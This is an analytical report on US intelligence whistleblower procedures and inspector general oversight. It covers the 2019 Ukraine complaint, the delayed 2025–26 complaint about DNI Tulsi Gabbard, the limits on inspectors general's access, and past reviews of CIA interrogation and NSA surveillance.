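However, OLC accepted that the conduct of outsiders can qualify, for example if someone defrauds an intelligence agency or conspires with one of its employees. The president's position outside the intelligence community therefore could not settle the matter. The answer depended on whether his conduct was connected to an intelligence activity. Atkinson had suggested in a footnote that the halt in aid to Ukraine might involve the DNI's responsibility for the national intelligence budget, which would at least have concerned "funding". OLC did not discuss this possible connection in the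 public version of its opinion.

The Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency, which brings together federal inspectors general, wrote to OLC on October 22 in support of Atkinson. More than 60 inspectors general signed the letter, including all those in the intelligence community, according to Government Executive's *IGs Unite Against Justice Legal Opinion* (2019). The council also argued that misusing an intelligence computer system to hide the record of the call would relate to the DNI's operations, Euronews (2019) reported.

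The Office of Legal Counsel (2019) replied three days later that Atkinson had not assessed this allegation and that nobody had identified a rule against using the system in that way. It also quoted Maguire's testimony that the White House's handling of its transcripts was outside his authority. The testimony is the strongest part of the reply, since the definition excluded activities that the DNI did not supervise. The point about Atkinson is weaker, because the law told the ICIG to decide whether a complaint appeared credible, without requiring him to rule on each allegation separately.

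### Who was entitled to decide?

Even if OLC was right about the call, Maguire may not have had the authority to act on its view instead of Atkinson's. In 2019, the law required the ICIG to determine whether a complaint appeared credible and the DNI to forward what the ICIG sent. It did not specify who should determine whether the complaint was an urgent concern.

OLC argued that every official with a duty under a law must check that the law's terms apply. If a complaint was not an urgent concern, it said, the procedure had never properly begun and the DNI had no duty to forward the complaint. The inspectors general answered that Congress had entrusted this decision to the ICIG. Talking Points Memo's *Inspectors General Bash DOJ Handling Of Ukraine Whistleblower's Complaint* quotes them as saying that nobody else should "second-guess" an inspector general's good-faith finding.

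Coogle also defends the ICIG's authority, without taking a position on whether the call was an urgent concern. She argues that the ICWPA offered employees little protection from punishment, so they had to be able to rely on an independent official to handle their complaints. OLC gave a more political official the power to stop those complaints. She contrasts the 2019 opinion, which she says undermined a reporting channel Congress had already created, with two opinions from the 1990s, in which OLC read whistleblower laws narrowly and exposed gaps that Congress then closed.

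The critics have the stronger argument. The DNI's seven days began when he received the ICIG's transmittal, and the law let him add comments to it. A DNI who thought a complaint was not an urgent concern could have said so in the comments and let the committees judge. OLC was right that no sentence in the law gave the ICIG the power to decide whether a complaint qualified. But OLC's reading gave that power to an official whose agencies might be the subject of the complaint, and the law barred the courts from reviewing the decision.

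Atkinson also worried about employees who used the procedure in good faith, only for the Justice Department to decide later that their complaint was not an urgent concern. He asked whether they would still have legal protection from reprisal. In their October letter, which Euronews quoted, the inspectors general warned that this uncertainty would discourage people from reporting. OLC answered that its opinion did not interpret those protections and that other laws covered good-faith reports to an inspector general.

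### What moved the complaint?

The duty to forward complaints had little direct effect. Maguire missed his deadline without consequence, and his office never accepted that the duty applied. According to a *New York Times* article reposted by the National Whistleblower Center, OLC's memorandum was still in effect a month after the release. The separate duty to report disagreements was more useful because it gave Atkinson a legal basis for going back to the committee on September 17.

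The evidence that Atkinson's first letter had an effect is better. Schiff demanded the complaint the day after Atkinson sent the letter, and the subpoena followed within the week. OLC disagreed with Atkinson about the law, but it wrote in its October letter that his notification "began an accommodation process with Congress that led directly to" Trump's decision to release the documents. OLC had a reason to give this account, since it implied that Congress could get what it needed without a duty to forward the complaint, but the order of events supports it.

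The subpoena did not produce the complaint by its deadline. The hearing that arose from the same dispute may have done more to get it released, because it set a date on which Maguire would have to explain himself in public. The complaint reached Congress the evening before that date. At the hearing, Maguire thanked Schiff for the one-week postponement, which he said had given the executive branch time to complete its consultations. The *New York Times* article also reported that Maguire had brokered a compromise under pressure from Schiff.

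The press reported what the complaint was about, which Atkinson could not disclose even to the committee. Trump released the rough transcript a week after the *Washington Post* article. The timing suggests that the coverage mattered, but the approaching hearing or the impeachment inquiry may also have prompted the release. The leak was also less reliable than the complaint. As PBS (2019) noted, the newspaper had reported that Trump made a "promise" to a foreign leader, and Nunes told the hearing that the transcript disproved this.

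Trump's decision was the immediate cause of the release. Maguire testified that he could share everything only after Trump had declassified the record of the call and waived privilege. Most likely, Atkinson's notice gave the committee something to demand, and the press reports and the hearing made it politically damaging for Trump to refuse. Without the press reports, Schiff would have been demanding the complaint without knowing its subject, because nobody was allowed to tell him.

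### What happened to the people and the law

Trump's supporters soon began an online campaign to identify the complainant, according to a November 2019 *Washington Post* report that Coogle cites. The government had still not officially disclosed the person's identity when Coogle wrote in 2020. DeVine explains that the law's confidentiality rules bind the inspector general who handles a complaint, but do not stop a journalist or a member of Congress from publishing the complainant's name.

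The House impeached Trump in December 2019, and the Senate acquitted him in February 2020. On April 3, Trump notified the intelligence committees that he would remove Atkinson in 30 days. The law required 30 days' notice and a statement of his reasons. Trump wrote that he no longer had the fullest confidence in Atkinson, but did not say why. His remarks to reporters the next day connected the removal to the complaint. He said Atkinson had done a "terrible job" and had taken a "fake report" to Congress. Atkinson said in a statement that it was hard not to think he had lost the president's confidence because he had carried out his legal duties.

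Congress later fixed two of the defects the case had exposed by passing the "sole authority" amendment and widening the definition of an urgent concern. If both changes had been in force in 2019, Maguire could not have substituted OLC's judgment for Atkinson's. Atkinson would still have had to connect the call to an intelligence activity, but the decision would have been his. But neither change stops a president from claiming privilege over a complaint, and neither clearly lets the employee go to the committees if the DNI then withholds it.

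## Did the amended law work when a complaint concerned the intelligence director in 2025?

In May 2025, an intelligence employee completed a complaint about Tulsi Gabbard, then the DNI. One of the amendments Congress had made to the law since 2019 worked. The acting ICIG decided that the allegations would amount to an urgent concern if true, and nobody in the executive branch overrode her decision. But 257 days passed before any member of Congress saw the complaint, and that copy was heavily redacted. For most of that time, the employee was waiting for security guidance from Gabbard, and the law sets no deadline for providing it.

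| Date | Event | Days since completion |
|---|---|---|
| May 21, 2025 | The employee completes the complaint | 0 |
| June 4 | The acting ICIG finds an urgent concern if the allegations are true, but cannot decide whether they are credible | 14 |
| June 6 | The employee asks for security guidance | 16 |
| June 9 | The acting ICIG finds one allegation not credible | 19 |
| November 21 | The employee's lawyers write to Gabbard and copy the intelligence committees | 184 |
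| December 4 | The new ICIG raises the request with Gabbard in person | 197 |
| January 30, 2026 | Gabbard gives guidance to the ICIG, but not to the employee | 254 |
| February 2 | The ICIG carries the complaint to the Gang of Eight | 257 |
| February 24 | Two senior Democrats write that the employee still has no guidance | 279 |

### What the employee alleged

The complaint is still secret. Most of what the public knows about its handling comes from a letter that Christopher Fox, who became ICIG in October 2025, sent to the leaders of the intelligence committees on February 2, 2026. According to CBS News' *Intelligence watchdog shares whistleblower complaint involving Gabbard with Congress after monthslong delay* (2026), Fox described two allegations. The first was that someone had limited the distribution of a highly classified intelligence report for political reasons. The second was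 that an intelligence agency's legal office had failed to refer a potential crime to the Justice Department, also for political reasons.

The Associated Press article *Gabbard's office warns attorney against sharing classified complaint with Congress* identified that legal office as Gabbard's own. The employee's lawyers quoted Fox as referring only to "the responsible IC element's Office of General Counsel," without naming the agency.

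News outlets citing anonymous sources reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had intercepted a call in which two foreign nationals discussed Iran and mentioned someone close to President Trump. The *Wall Street Journal* identified that person as Trump's son-in-law, Jared Kushner. According to The Daily Beast's *Trump's Tie to Whistleblower Report Tulsi Hid in Safe Busted*, the employee's lawyer, Andrew Bakaj, told the *Guardian* that Gabbard took a paper copy of the intelligence to the White House chief of staff. Bakaj said she told the NSA the next day to send the details to her office instead of publishing them to other agencies. Gabbard's press secretary called the report false. The Associated Press could not immediately confirm the other outlets' accounts.

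### Where the 257 days went

According to the employee's lawyers in Whistleblower Aid's *Response to February 7, 2026 Correspondence Received February 9, 2026* (2026), the employee first approached the ICIG's office in mid-April 2025 with a single page. It left out the most restricted information because the employee did not know who in the office had access to it. Investigators then asked for the underlying evidence and told the employee how to submit it, and that submission completed the complaint on May 21. Whistleblower Aid is a nonprofit legal organization whose chief legal counsel, Bakaj, had also represented the 2019 complainant. Gabbard's office said instead that the employee caused the classification problem by taking the "unprecedented step" of putting highly classified intelligence in the intake form.

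Tamara Johnson, a career official serving as acting ICIG, used all 14 days allowed for her decision. On June 6, her office told the employee that they could still contact the committees directly once they had security guidance from the DNI. That same day, the employee gave notice and asked for the guidance, and Johnson's counsel passed the request to Gabbard's acting general counsel.

Three days later, Johnson received new evidence and decided that the first allegation did not appear credible. She still could not assess the second. Fox later wrote that Johnson's new finding had "no legal effect" on the employee's right to go to the committees. The employee's lawyers say nobody told their client about the finding, and that they learned of it from Fox's letter eight months later. The law requires the ICIG to report each action to the employee within three days, so if the lawyers are right,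 Johnson's office probably broke that rule.

The ICIG's office reminded Gabbard's lawyers of the request at least once a month. The guidance came 238 days after the employee asked for it. Fox attributed the delay to the complexity of the classification, the need to clear lawyers in Gabbard's office to read the complaint, changes in that office's leadership, and a 43-day government shutdown that began on October 1. The shutdown can account for less than a fifth of the wait, and 117 days had already passed when it began.

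The need to clear the lawyers explains more of the delay. Fox got access to the complaint only in late October, and Jack Dever, Gabbard's new general counsel, could not read it until December 1. Officials had to be approved to read the complaint before they could advise on who else could be told about it. These approvals are a real obstacle in a highly restricted matter, but Gabbard's office could have started on them in June.

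Fox and Dever raised the request with Gabbard on December 4. According to Fox, she said she had not known it was outstanding and would provide the guidance as soon as she could. She later wrote on X that she had known of the complaint in June but thought the matter had ended when Johnson found it not credible. Her account is plausible up to December, because the monthly reminders went to her lawyers, but it does not explain the next 57 days. She wrote that she took "immediate action", but Dever told Fox on December 4 that the guidance would have to wait while the White House counsel considered whether to claim executive privilege.

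Congress seems to have learned late that the complaint existed. The Daily Beast's *Tulsi Gabbard Whistleblower Pleads to Talk About Complaint She Hid* quotes Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, as saying that lawmakers did not know about the whistleblower until November, the month Bakaj sent the committees a copy of his letter to Gabbard. Fox and Dever met her 13 days after the date of that letter. The letter may have prompted them to act sooner, although both men were also new to the matter and the government had only just reopened. The employee had been free since May to tell the committees that a complaint existed, and earlier notice might have led to earlier questions.

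### Did Gabbard miss a deadline?

Warner said the law gave Gabbard 21 days (Klepper, 2026, *Republicans reject complaint about Gabbard as Democrats question time it took*). That figure combines the 14 days the ICIG has to assess a complaint and the seven days the DNI has to forward it. By that measure, the complaint took about 12 times as long as it should have, and almost six times as long as the 2019 complaint.

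The seven days begin only when the Intelligence Community Inspector General (ICIG) sends the DNI the complaint with a decision on its credibility. Fox's timeline, as CBS News reported it, includes no such step. A chart in the ICIG's *Semiannual Report* (2026) shows only credible complaints going to the DNI to be forwarded within seven days. The chart gives no time limit for the DNI's guidance to other employees.

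The text of the law gives Warner some support. In 2019, Atkinson read it as requiring a complaint to be forwarded even when the ICIG has not found it credible. On that reading, Johnson should have sent the complaint to Gabbard in June, and Gabbard should have passed it on within a week, so Johnson, rather than Gabbard, made the first mistake. The law also makes no provision for an ICIG who cannot decide whether an allegation is credible, and Johnson remained undecided about the second allegation throughout.

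Dever wrote to Bakaj that the law set no timeline for the guidance and that Gabbard had followed the law throughout. Bakaj and his co-counsel, Mark Zaid, conceded that he might be "technically correct" about the timeline but argued that no reasonable person would think Congress had left the period open-ended. Their reading better fits what Congress wanted, since it gave officials days rather than months for the other steps. But the text of the law favors Dever, and without a date in it, it is hard to say when Gabbard's delay became unlawful.

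Gabbard was also deciding how an employee could tell Congress about Gabbard's own conduct. Salon's *Tulsi Gabbard's conflict of interest — and hypocrisy* (2026), a commentary by a lawyer who has represented intelligence whistleblowers, criticizes her handling of the complaint mainly on this ground. The law does not designate anyone to act in the DNI's place when a complaint is about the DNI.

### What the lawmakers were allowed to see

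Fox took the complaint to Congress on the evening of Monday, February 2, the day the *Wall Street Journal* revealed that it existed. Several members of the Gang of Eight and their staff read it that evening, and others saw it later. They had to hand it back and could not take notes. Under this "read-and-return" arrangement, they could not study the text again, compare it with later testimony or show it to a specialist. Other members of the intelligence committees did not see it.

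Fox defended the tight control, writing that the intelligence behind the complaint was the most sensitive his office had ever received in an urgent concern case. He added that the agency it came from would normally allow only oral briefings to the Gang of Eight, so letting lawmakers read a document gave them more access than usual. Only one earlier complaint, in 2020, had required delivery by hand. Sensitivity is a good reason to limit the audience but a weaker one for the eight-month wait, because the agency already had a way to brief Congress on such material.

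Gabbard's office argued that the hand delivery satisfied its duty to notify Congress. The employee's lawyers answered that their client had a separate right to explain the complaint to the committees, and that Fox's summary could not replace the employee's because the two understood the complaint differently. The law supports the lawyers because it allows an employee in this position to contact either or both committees directly, and delivering a document to the Gang of Eight did not give the employee a meeting.

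The redactions caused a further dispute. In a letter of February 24, Warner and Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House committee, told Gabbard that the complaint was too heavily redacted for them to confirm the press reports about Kushner (Office of Senator Warner, 2026). Members of the Gang of Eight had asked for the intelligence report itself, and Gabbard's office replied that it could not provide an unredacted copy "due to the assertion of executive privilege". Gabbard had written earlier that Fox had shared both the complaint and the "referenced intelligence" with lawmakers, but Warner and Himes wrote that the report had not been made available to Congress.

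They called the claim of privilege unprecedented for this kind of report, and asked whether the president had made it himself, when, and on what basis. They argued that privilege usually protects what presidents and their senior advisers say to one another, and that Kushner was not a senior official. It also did not seem necessary for hiding his name, since agencies routinely mask the names of Americans in intelligence reports. Their argument is strong on the public facts. Privilege might cover any discussion of the report between Gabbard and the White House, but it is harder to see how it would cover an intercept that the NSA had produced beforehand. The basis for the claim is not public, so nobody outside the executive branch can fully assess it.

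Trump waived privilege in 2019. In 2026, the Gang of Eight received a complaint about the handling of an intelligence report but could not read the full report.

### The warning to the lawyer

Gabbard's guidance of January 30 covered how Fox should deliver the complaint, but not how the employee could speak to anyone. In Whistleblower Aid's *Notice of Intent to Contact Congressional Intelligence Committees* (2026), dated February 3, Bakaj wrote that he had received "zero guidance". He noted that he was eligible for Top Secret information and asked to be read in. He said he would offer the committees an unclassified briefing on February 9 if no guidance came by February 6.

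In a reply that arrived on the morning of February 9, Dever warned that Bakaj or his client could break the law by revealing classified information, even inadvertently. The Associated Press reported that they could face criminal charges. The risk was real, because an unclassified talk about a secret intercept can easily give something away, and a lawyer who is not read in may not know which details are secret. But Dever's own office controlled the guidance and Bakaj's access, both of which would have reduced the risk.

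The warning appears to have worked. Later that day, in Whistleblower Aid's *Matter Concerning Highly Sensitive Intelligence Community Whistleblower Disclosure* (2026), Bakaj asked the committees to help him get an answer from Gabbard. Two days later, he and Zaid wrote that they wanted to wait for guidance before any briefing, even an unclassified one.

### Was there anything in the complaint?

The Republican chairmen of both committees rejected the complaint within days of its delivery. Rick Crawford of the House committee said that Johnson and Fox had both concluded it was not credible, and he called the coverage an attempt to smear Gabbard. Tom Cotton of the Senate committee said it looked like another effort by the president's critics to undermine policies they disliked. Himes said he had concerns about the complaint's contents and the delay (Bertrand, 2026, *Whistleblower complaint centers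 on sharing of classified intelligence*).

Johnson's finding is good evidence against the allegation that someone restricted the report for political reasons. She had seen evidence that remains secret, and she had no obvious motive to protect Gabbard. But Crawford and Cotton applied her finding to the whole complaint, even though she made no finding on the alleged failure to report a crime. Her office closed the case in June 2025 and did not investigate further, so this allegation was still unresolved when Crawford and Cotton dismissed it.

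Fox wrote that he would probably not have treated the allegations as an urgent concern if they had come to him, partly because the office had closed the case without investigating further. That is a weak reason, since the legal test is how serious the alleged problem is, and an office can fail to investigate a serious problem. Despite his own view, Fox wrote that he "must respect the lawful determination" of his predecessor, and he kept asking for the guidance.

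His restraint shows that under the 2022 amendment, the DNI could no longer rely on OLC to overrule the ICIG about what counts as an urgent concern, as Maguire had in 2019. Gabbard's office argued about classification and timing instead. But the amendment protects an employee only if the ICIG agrees with them. If Fox had received the complaint first and rejected it, as he said he probably would have, the procedure would have ended there, according to his office's chart. His office received seven complaints under the ICWPA between October 2025 and March 2026. None had gone to Congress by the end of March, although two complainants were ineligible and a third withdrew.

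### Gabbard's adviser in the ICIG's office

On May 9, 2025, while the employee was still completing the complaint, Gabbard placed one of her senior advisers, Dennis Kirk, in the ICIG's office. The *Washington Post* reported in June that he still answered to her. Representative Stephen Lynch, a Democrat, wrote to Johnson that the appointment raised questions about her office's independence. Gabbard's press secretary replied that Kirk was there as part of the transition team and had found "overwhelming and intentional politicization" by Johnson's staff.

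Whistleblower Aid included the appointment in its chronology but did not allege that Kirk had handled the complaint. Johnson's first decision, nearly four weeks after he arrived, also went partly against Gabbard. But an employee considering a complaint against the DNI would have good reason to hesitate if one of her advisers was working in the office that receives such complaints. Fox had also been an aide to Gabbard, and the Senate confirmed him 51 to 47 along party lines.

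### After February 2026

Bakaj and Zaid gave Dever until February 13 to provide the guidance and threatened to sue if he did not. No lawsuit appears to have followed, and one would have had to overcome the law's ban on judicial review. There is also no public sign that the employee received guidance after Warner and Himes asked for it on February 24.

Gabbard was still director of national intelligence (DNI) in May. By the end of July she had left under pressure from Trump because of disagreements over Iran, according to a July 2026 post by Tim Cushing on the technology blog Techdirt. Jay Clayton was DNI by October. The duty to give guidance belongs to the office, so Clayton, who was not the person accused, could provide the guidance Gabbard had not.

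Democrats won control of both chambers in the elections of November 3, 2026, and Himes is due to become chairman of the House committee in January. In a Reuters interview published in The Straits Times as *House Democrats to investigate Trump's handling of US spy agencies* (2026), he promised to investigate political pressure on the agencies, with retaliatory firings as one focus. As chairman, he will be in a much stronger position to seek the intelligence report he requested in February, but the claim of privilege would still be an obstacle.

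The White House has signaled that it will resist the new majority more generally. Its counsel, Will Scharf, warned that congressional subpoenas could lead to investigations by the executive branch, according to CBS News' *Top White House lawyer warns of "blatant criminality" in Democrats' investigations push*. After threats from Stephen Miller, another Trump aide, Himes (2026) wrote that the incoming chairmen would "not be intimidated out of doing our jobs".

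### Would a deadline fix the problem?

The simplest fix would be to give the DNI a deadline for issuing guidance, such as the seven days allowed for forwarding a complaint. In *Statement for the Record*, Fox (2026) reported "systemic delays" in his office's handling of urgent concerns, but the bill he supported would give the office criminal investigators and, as he describes it, set no deadline for guidance.

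The objection to a deadline is that some secrets take longer to protect than others. Gabbard's office said this complaint needed an extensive legal and security review because it contained so many classified details. If the law let the employee speak after the deadline, even though officials had not yet worked out who could safely hear the employee, a careless remark could reveal that the United States was intercepting a particular person's calls, and the source would be lost if that person changed phones.

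This is a good argument against letting employees speak as soon as a deadline passes, but a weaker one against having a deadline. Guidance only has to settle whom the employee may talk to, where and how. In June 2025, Gabbard could have arranged for the employee to brief the Gang of Eight orally in a secure room, as the originating agency's rules already allowed, and decided later whether to widen the audience. The employee has since offered to speak to that group and its cleared staff.

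A deadline would also need a consequence for missing it, since Maguire missed his in 2019 and nothing happened to him. Congress could let a security officer in the ICIG's office give the guidance if the DNI does not, much as the Senate Intelligence Committee proposed in 2022. But the officer would need access to the secret, and a president who accepts OLC's view would object to a junior official authorizing its disclosure.

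A more modest rule would require the DNI to tell the committees within a week that an employee had asked for guidance, and to explain any delay. The notice need not reveal anything about the complaint's contents. Bakaj similarly told CBS News that somebody could have phoned Congress to say a complicated complaint was coming. Under such a rule, the committees would have known about the request in June rather than November.

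None of these changes would remove the conflict of interest when the complaint is about the DNI. Congress could give the job to the head of the agency that produced the intelligence, but in this case the complaint also accused an agency's legal office. The ICIG would be a more natural choice because the ICIG has already received the complaint, but only if the ICIG's staff could get access to the underlying material in time.

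## How independent are the inspectors general, and what can they see?

Inspectors general in the intelligence agencies and the Department of Defense have a legal right to read secret records and question people who work on secret programs. But they work under the heads of the agencies they investigate. An agency head can stop an inquiry on national security grounds, and the president can dismiss an inspector general. In 2003 and 2004, the CIA's inspector general documented abuse in a highly secret interrogation program. The NSA's inspector general gained access to a secret surveillance program only about ten months after it began.

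### Appointment, supervision and removal

For decades the CIA's inspector general was an ordinary agency official. According to the CIA, the inspector general and the office's staff often went on to jobs in the parts of the agency they had investigated. The Church Committee found in 1976 that the office had trouble getting information and spotting problems, a speaker recalled at a Senate Intelligence Committee hearing in 1988. The CIA said it had fixed these faults, but they came up again after the Iran-Contra affair, in which officials secretly sold arms to Iran and used the proceeds to fund Nicaraguan rebels. In 1989 Congress created an independent inspector general for the CIA.

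The president now appoints the CIA's inspector general and the ICIG with the Senate's consent. The law requires the president to choose them without regard to political affiliation, and they must have experience in intelligence or, for the ICIG, in national security more broadly. These rules do not bar people with ties to the officials they will oversee. Fox, Gabbard's former aide, met the experience requirement. ODNI's *DNI Tulsi Gabbard Welcomes Chris Fox as Intelligence Community Inspector General* (2025) credited him with nearly two decades in national security.

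Both inspectors general work under the "general supervision" of the DNI or the CIA director, but they must also keep the intelligence committees informed of significant problems. Much of this information passes through the agency head. Under the U.S. Code, for example, the CIA's inspector general reports a serious or flagrant problem to the director, who has seven days to send the report to the committees. The inspector general must notify the committees immediately in a few situations, such as an unresolved dispute with the director, an investigation of a senior official, or a failure to get important documents after trying every alternative.

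Only the president can remove either inspector general. Since December 2022, the president has had to give the intelligence committees "detailed and case-specific reasons" at least 30 days before removing one. Trump's short letter about Atkinson in 2020 would not have met that standard. The president must also normally give 15 days' notice before placing an inspector general on leave, and generally cannot place one on leave during the 30 days before a removal.

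If the inspector general leaves, the deputy becomes acting inspector general unless the president chooses somebody else. The president's choice must have worked in an inspector general's office for at least 90 days of the previous year, so a president cannot simply move a White House aide into the job. However, the law does not limit the reasons for dismissing an inspector general. A president who disliked an inspector general's findings could say so in the letter and remove the inspector general a month later.

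### Records, witnesses and subpoenas

The ICIG has the right to question any employee or contractor in the intelligence community and to see all records about programs within the DNI's responsibility. Under the U.S. Code, the level of classification or compartmentation alone does not justify refusing access. Employees who refuse to cooperate can lose their jobs, and contractors can lose their contracts. But the DNI or another official has to impose these penalties, so the ICIG depends on the agencies' leaders to enforce its rights.

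Subpoenas, which are legal orders that a court can enforce, do not fill this gap. The ICIG and the CIA's inspector general can subpoena documents from companies and private individuals, but not from government agencies, and they cannot subpoena testimony. The U.S. Code's *Additional provisions with respect to the Inspector General* lets the Department of Defense's inspector general subpoena testimony, but not from federal employees, and the inspector general must tell the attorney general a week before issuing the subpoena.

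In the Gray Heron example, most of the 40 people with access work for the contractor. If the Department of Defense runs the program, its inspector general could legally compel one of the contractor's engineers to explain why the submarine ignored the abort command. If the CIA runs it, its inspector general could subpoena the contractor's test reports, but an engineer who refused to talk would risk only losing their job, and a former engineer might face no penalty at all.

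Senior officials can also decline to talk. The Defense Department's inspector general examined Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's use of the messaging app Signal to discuss military strikes in Yemen. The office reported in December 2025 that Hegseth had declined an interview and sent a written statement instead. Another official had mistakenly added a journalist to the chat, and the journalist had published the messages, so the office could still complete its review. Such records from an unacknowledged program are much less likely to become public.

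### When an agency head can stop an inquiry

The U.S. Congress' *Inspector General Act of 1978* (1978) generally forbids an agency head to prevent an inspector general from starting or finishing an audit or investigation, but Congress made exceptions for agencies that handle secrets. *Statutory Authorities to Prohibit Inspector General Activities*, a GAO review, reports that by 2009 the heads of six agencies covered by the act could stop an inquiry, and that the CIA director had the same power under a separate law. In 2010, Congress also gave this power to the Director of National Intelligence when it created the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community.

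| | DNI | CIA director | Secretary of defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| The inquiry may be stopped if this is | "necessary to protect vital national security interests" | "necessary to protect vital national security interests" | "necessary to preserve the national security interests" |
| Subjects covered | Any | Any | Five categories, including sensitive operational plans and intelligence |
| Explanation to Congress | DNI's reasons within seven days | Director's reasons within seven days | Inspector general's statement within 30 days, then the secretary's reasons within another 30 |
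| Who receives it | Intelligence committees | Intelligence committees | Armed services committees and other appropriate committees |

The secretary of defense has the broadest power to restrict an inspector general's work, even though the law lists the subjects it covers. The last of the five categories is any other matter whose disclosure would seriously threaten national security, which could include almost any special access program. The law does not require the national security interests at stake to be "vital". On these subjects, the secretary can direct the inspector general's work, forbid access to information, or stop an inquiry altogether.

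Congress can wait up to 60 days for an explanation. If the secretary stopped an inquiry into Gray Heron on March 1, 2027, the inspector general would have until March 31 to tell Congress, and the secretary would then have until April 30 to explain why. If the CIA ran the program, its director would have to give reasons by March 8. In either case, the committees could not reverse the decision themselves. They would have to persuade the agency head or use their control over the agency's budget.

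Congress considered giving the CIA director a narrower power to stop the inspector general's inquiries. In 1988 Charles Bowsher, the head of GAO, told the Senate committee that the power in an early version of the bill covered only subpoenas, audits and investigations "dealing with ongoing operations" (*Statement of Charles Bowsher, Comptroller General*). The law Congress passed has no such limit, so a director may also stop an inquiry into a program that has ended. The argument for doing so would usually be weaker because there is no operation left to disrupt, although sources may still be at risk.

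Congress gave the attorney general a similar power to stop inquiries that require access to sensitive information, as Danielle Brian explained in *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian on "All Means All"*. In a well-documented use of this power, Attorney General Janet Reno delayed publication of an inspector general's report in January 1998. The report covered allegations linking the CIA, Nicaraguan rebels and the crack cocaine trade. Reno cited law enforcement concerns, and the Justice Department released the report that July.

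No equally well-known case involves a DNI, CIA director or secretary of defense. That is only weak evidence that they don't use the power, because their explanations for using it may be classified and go to only a few lawmakers. An inspector general may also avoid a subject because the agency head would probably block the inquiry, so the power may have an effect even when no one uses it.

### The CIA interrogation review

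The CIA began questioning suspected terrorists in secret prisons abroad in 2002. That November, the head of its clandestine operations told John Helgerson, the agency's inspector general, about the program. By then, interrogators had repeatedly waterboarded a prisoner named Abu Zubaydah, pouring water over his cloth-covered face to make him feel he was drowning. In January 2003, the same official asked Helgerson to investigate a report that officers had used unauthorized methods on another prisoner, Abd al-Rahim al-Nashiri. Other CIA employees told Helgerson's office they were worried about human rights violations, and he opened a wider review.

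Helgerson's report, *Counterterrorism Detention and Interrogation Activities*, is dated May 7, 2004. His staff had interviewed more than 100 people and obtained more than 38,000 pages of documents. They also went abroad to examine 92 interrogation videotapes, on which they counted 83 applications of water to Abu Zubaydah. The Office of Legal Counsel had approved waterboarding in 2002 based on the CIA's description, but the tapes showed interrogators using far more water than that description implied. Some tapes were blank, and two waterboarding sessions were missing from the recordings.

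The report also described an officer threatening al-Nashiri with a handgun and a power drill without authorization. Helgerson found that the program had produced intelligence that helped the CIA identify and capture other suspects, but he could not easily measure how much of this was due to the harsh techniques.

This is about as good as an inspector general's work on a secret program gets. Insiders reported the problem to the office, and its investigators had enough access to check what they were told against the original evidence. Timing also mattered, because CIA officers destroyed the tapes in November 2005, and an investigator who arrived three years later could not have counted anything from them.

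The report affected the historical record more than it affected the program. George Tenet, the CIA director, suspended the harsh techniques within weeks of receiving it, but the agency resumed some of them that summer with new legal approval. The leaders of the intelligence committees could read the report in 2004, and the other members could read it in 2006. The public saw most of it only in 2009, after a lawsuit.

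In 2007 Michael Hayden, by then the CIA director, ordered an internal inquiry into how Helgerson's office conducted its investigations, after officers complained of unfair treatment. Helgerson agreed to several changes, including an ombudsman to hear complaints about his staff. Officers under investigation need some protection from a careless inspector general, but Hayden was a poor choice to judge whether Helgerson's criticism was fair, because he ran the agency Helgerson had criticized. *One Lantern in the Darkest Night*, a study of the office by the former CIA lawyer Radsan, called the record of the independent inspector general "mixed" at best.

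### The surveillance program of 2001

In October 2001, President George W. Bush authorized the NSA to intercept certain international communications of people in the United States without a court order. Congress later told five inspectors general to review the program, and they published their *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* in July 2009. The government released redacted versions of the classified volumes in 2015.

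According to the review, the NSA's inspector general was not given access to the surveillance program until August 2002. The White House controlled access for people who did not carry out the surveillance, including the inspector general. An inspector general does not open an inquiry into a program without having heard of it, so no agency head had to invoke a power to stop one or explain anything to Congress.

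Even after getting access, the inspector general could not examine everything that mattered. Jack Goldsmith, who took over OLC in October 2003, wrote in *The Terror Presidency* (2007) that the vice president's counsel, David Addington, refused to let the NSA's inspector general see the Justice Department's legal analysis of the program. The inspector general could therefore check whether NSA staff followed the president's instructions, but was poorly placed to judge whether the instructions were lawful.

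For more than a year and a half, John Yoo was the only lawyer in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel who analyzed the surveillance program's legality, and his own supervisor was not cleared to know about it. The inspectors general's 2009 report called this arrangement "extraordinary and inappropriate." Goldsmith and a colleague found serious flaws in Yoo's work after they gained access in 2003, and in March 2004 the Justice Department refused to certify part of the program as lawful. Bush then changed the program. The public learned of the surveillance from the *New York Times* in December 2005.

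The president could also block an inquiry by withholding clearances. In 2006 Bush denied them to the Justice Department's ethics office, which wanted to examine the conduct of the lawyers who had approved the program. The office closed its investigation, then reopened it the following year after he granted the clearances.

By 2009 the five inspectors general had far better access, but several key people declined interviews: Yoo, Addington, Tenet, former Attorney General John Ashcroft, and Andrew Card, Bush's former chief of staff. The review still established a great deal, though it came nearly eight years after the program began.

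The ICIG's statute would help in a similar case today, because officials could no longer cite compartmentation alone to refuse access to a program within the DNI's responsibility. But somebody would still have to tell the ICIG that the program existed. Helgerson learned about the interrogation program from the official in charge of it, while the NSA's inspector general had no such source in 2001.

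### Dismissals and other changes since January 2025

On January 24, 2025, four days into his second term, Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general by email, without giving Congress 30 days' notice or detailed reasons. They included Robert Storch, the Department of Defense inspector general, whose office covers most military special access programs. Hannibal Ware, who was also dismissed and who chaired the Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency, told the White House that the dismissals did not meet the legal requirements.

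Eight of the fired inspectors general sued. In September 2025, Judge Ana Reyes of the federal district court in Washington ruled that Trump had broken the law, but she declined to reinstate them, reasoning that he could send Congress the required notice and lawfully remove them again 30 days later. The ruling confirms that the notice rule is binding, but the rule gives inspectors general little protection from a president who ignores it.

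Newhouse's *Who watches the watchdogs?* (2026) reports that Trump had dismissed nearly 20 inspectors general by June 2026. One of the later dismissals, in February 2025, was of Paul Martin at the US Agency for International Development, a day after his office warned that cuts to the agency had weakened its control over aid money. Third Way's *Fraud Watchdogs* counts 74 statutory inspector general offices and notes that the dismissals left several without a permanent head. Acting inspectors general have the same legal powers, but those who hope for the permanent job have a reason to avoid offending the president.

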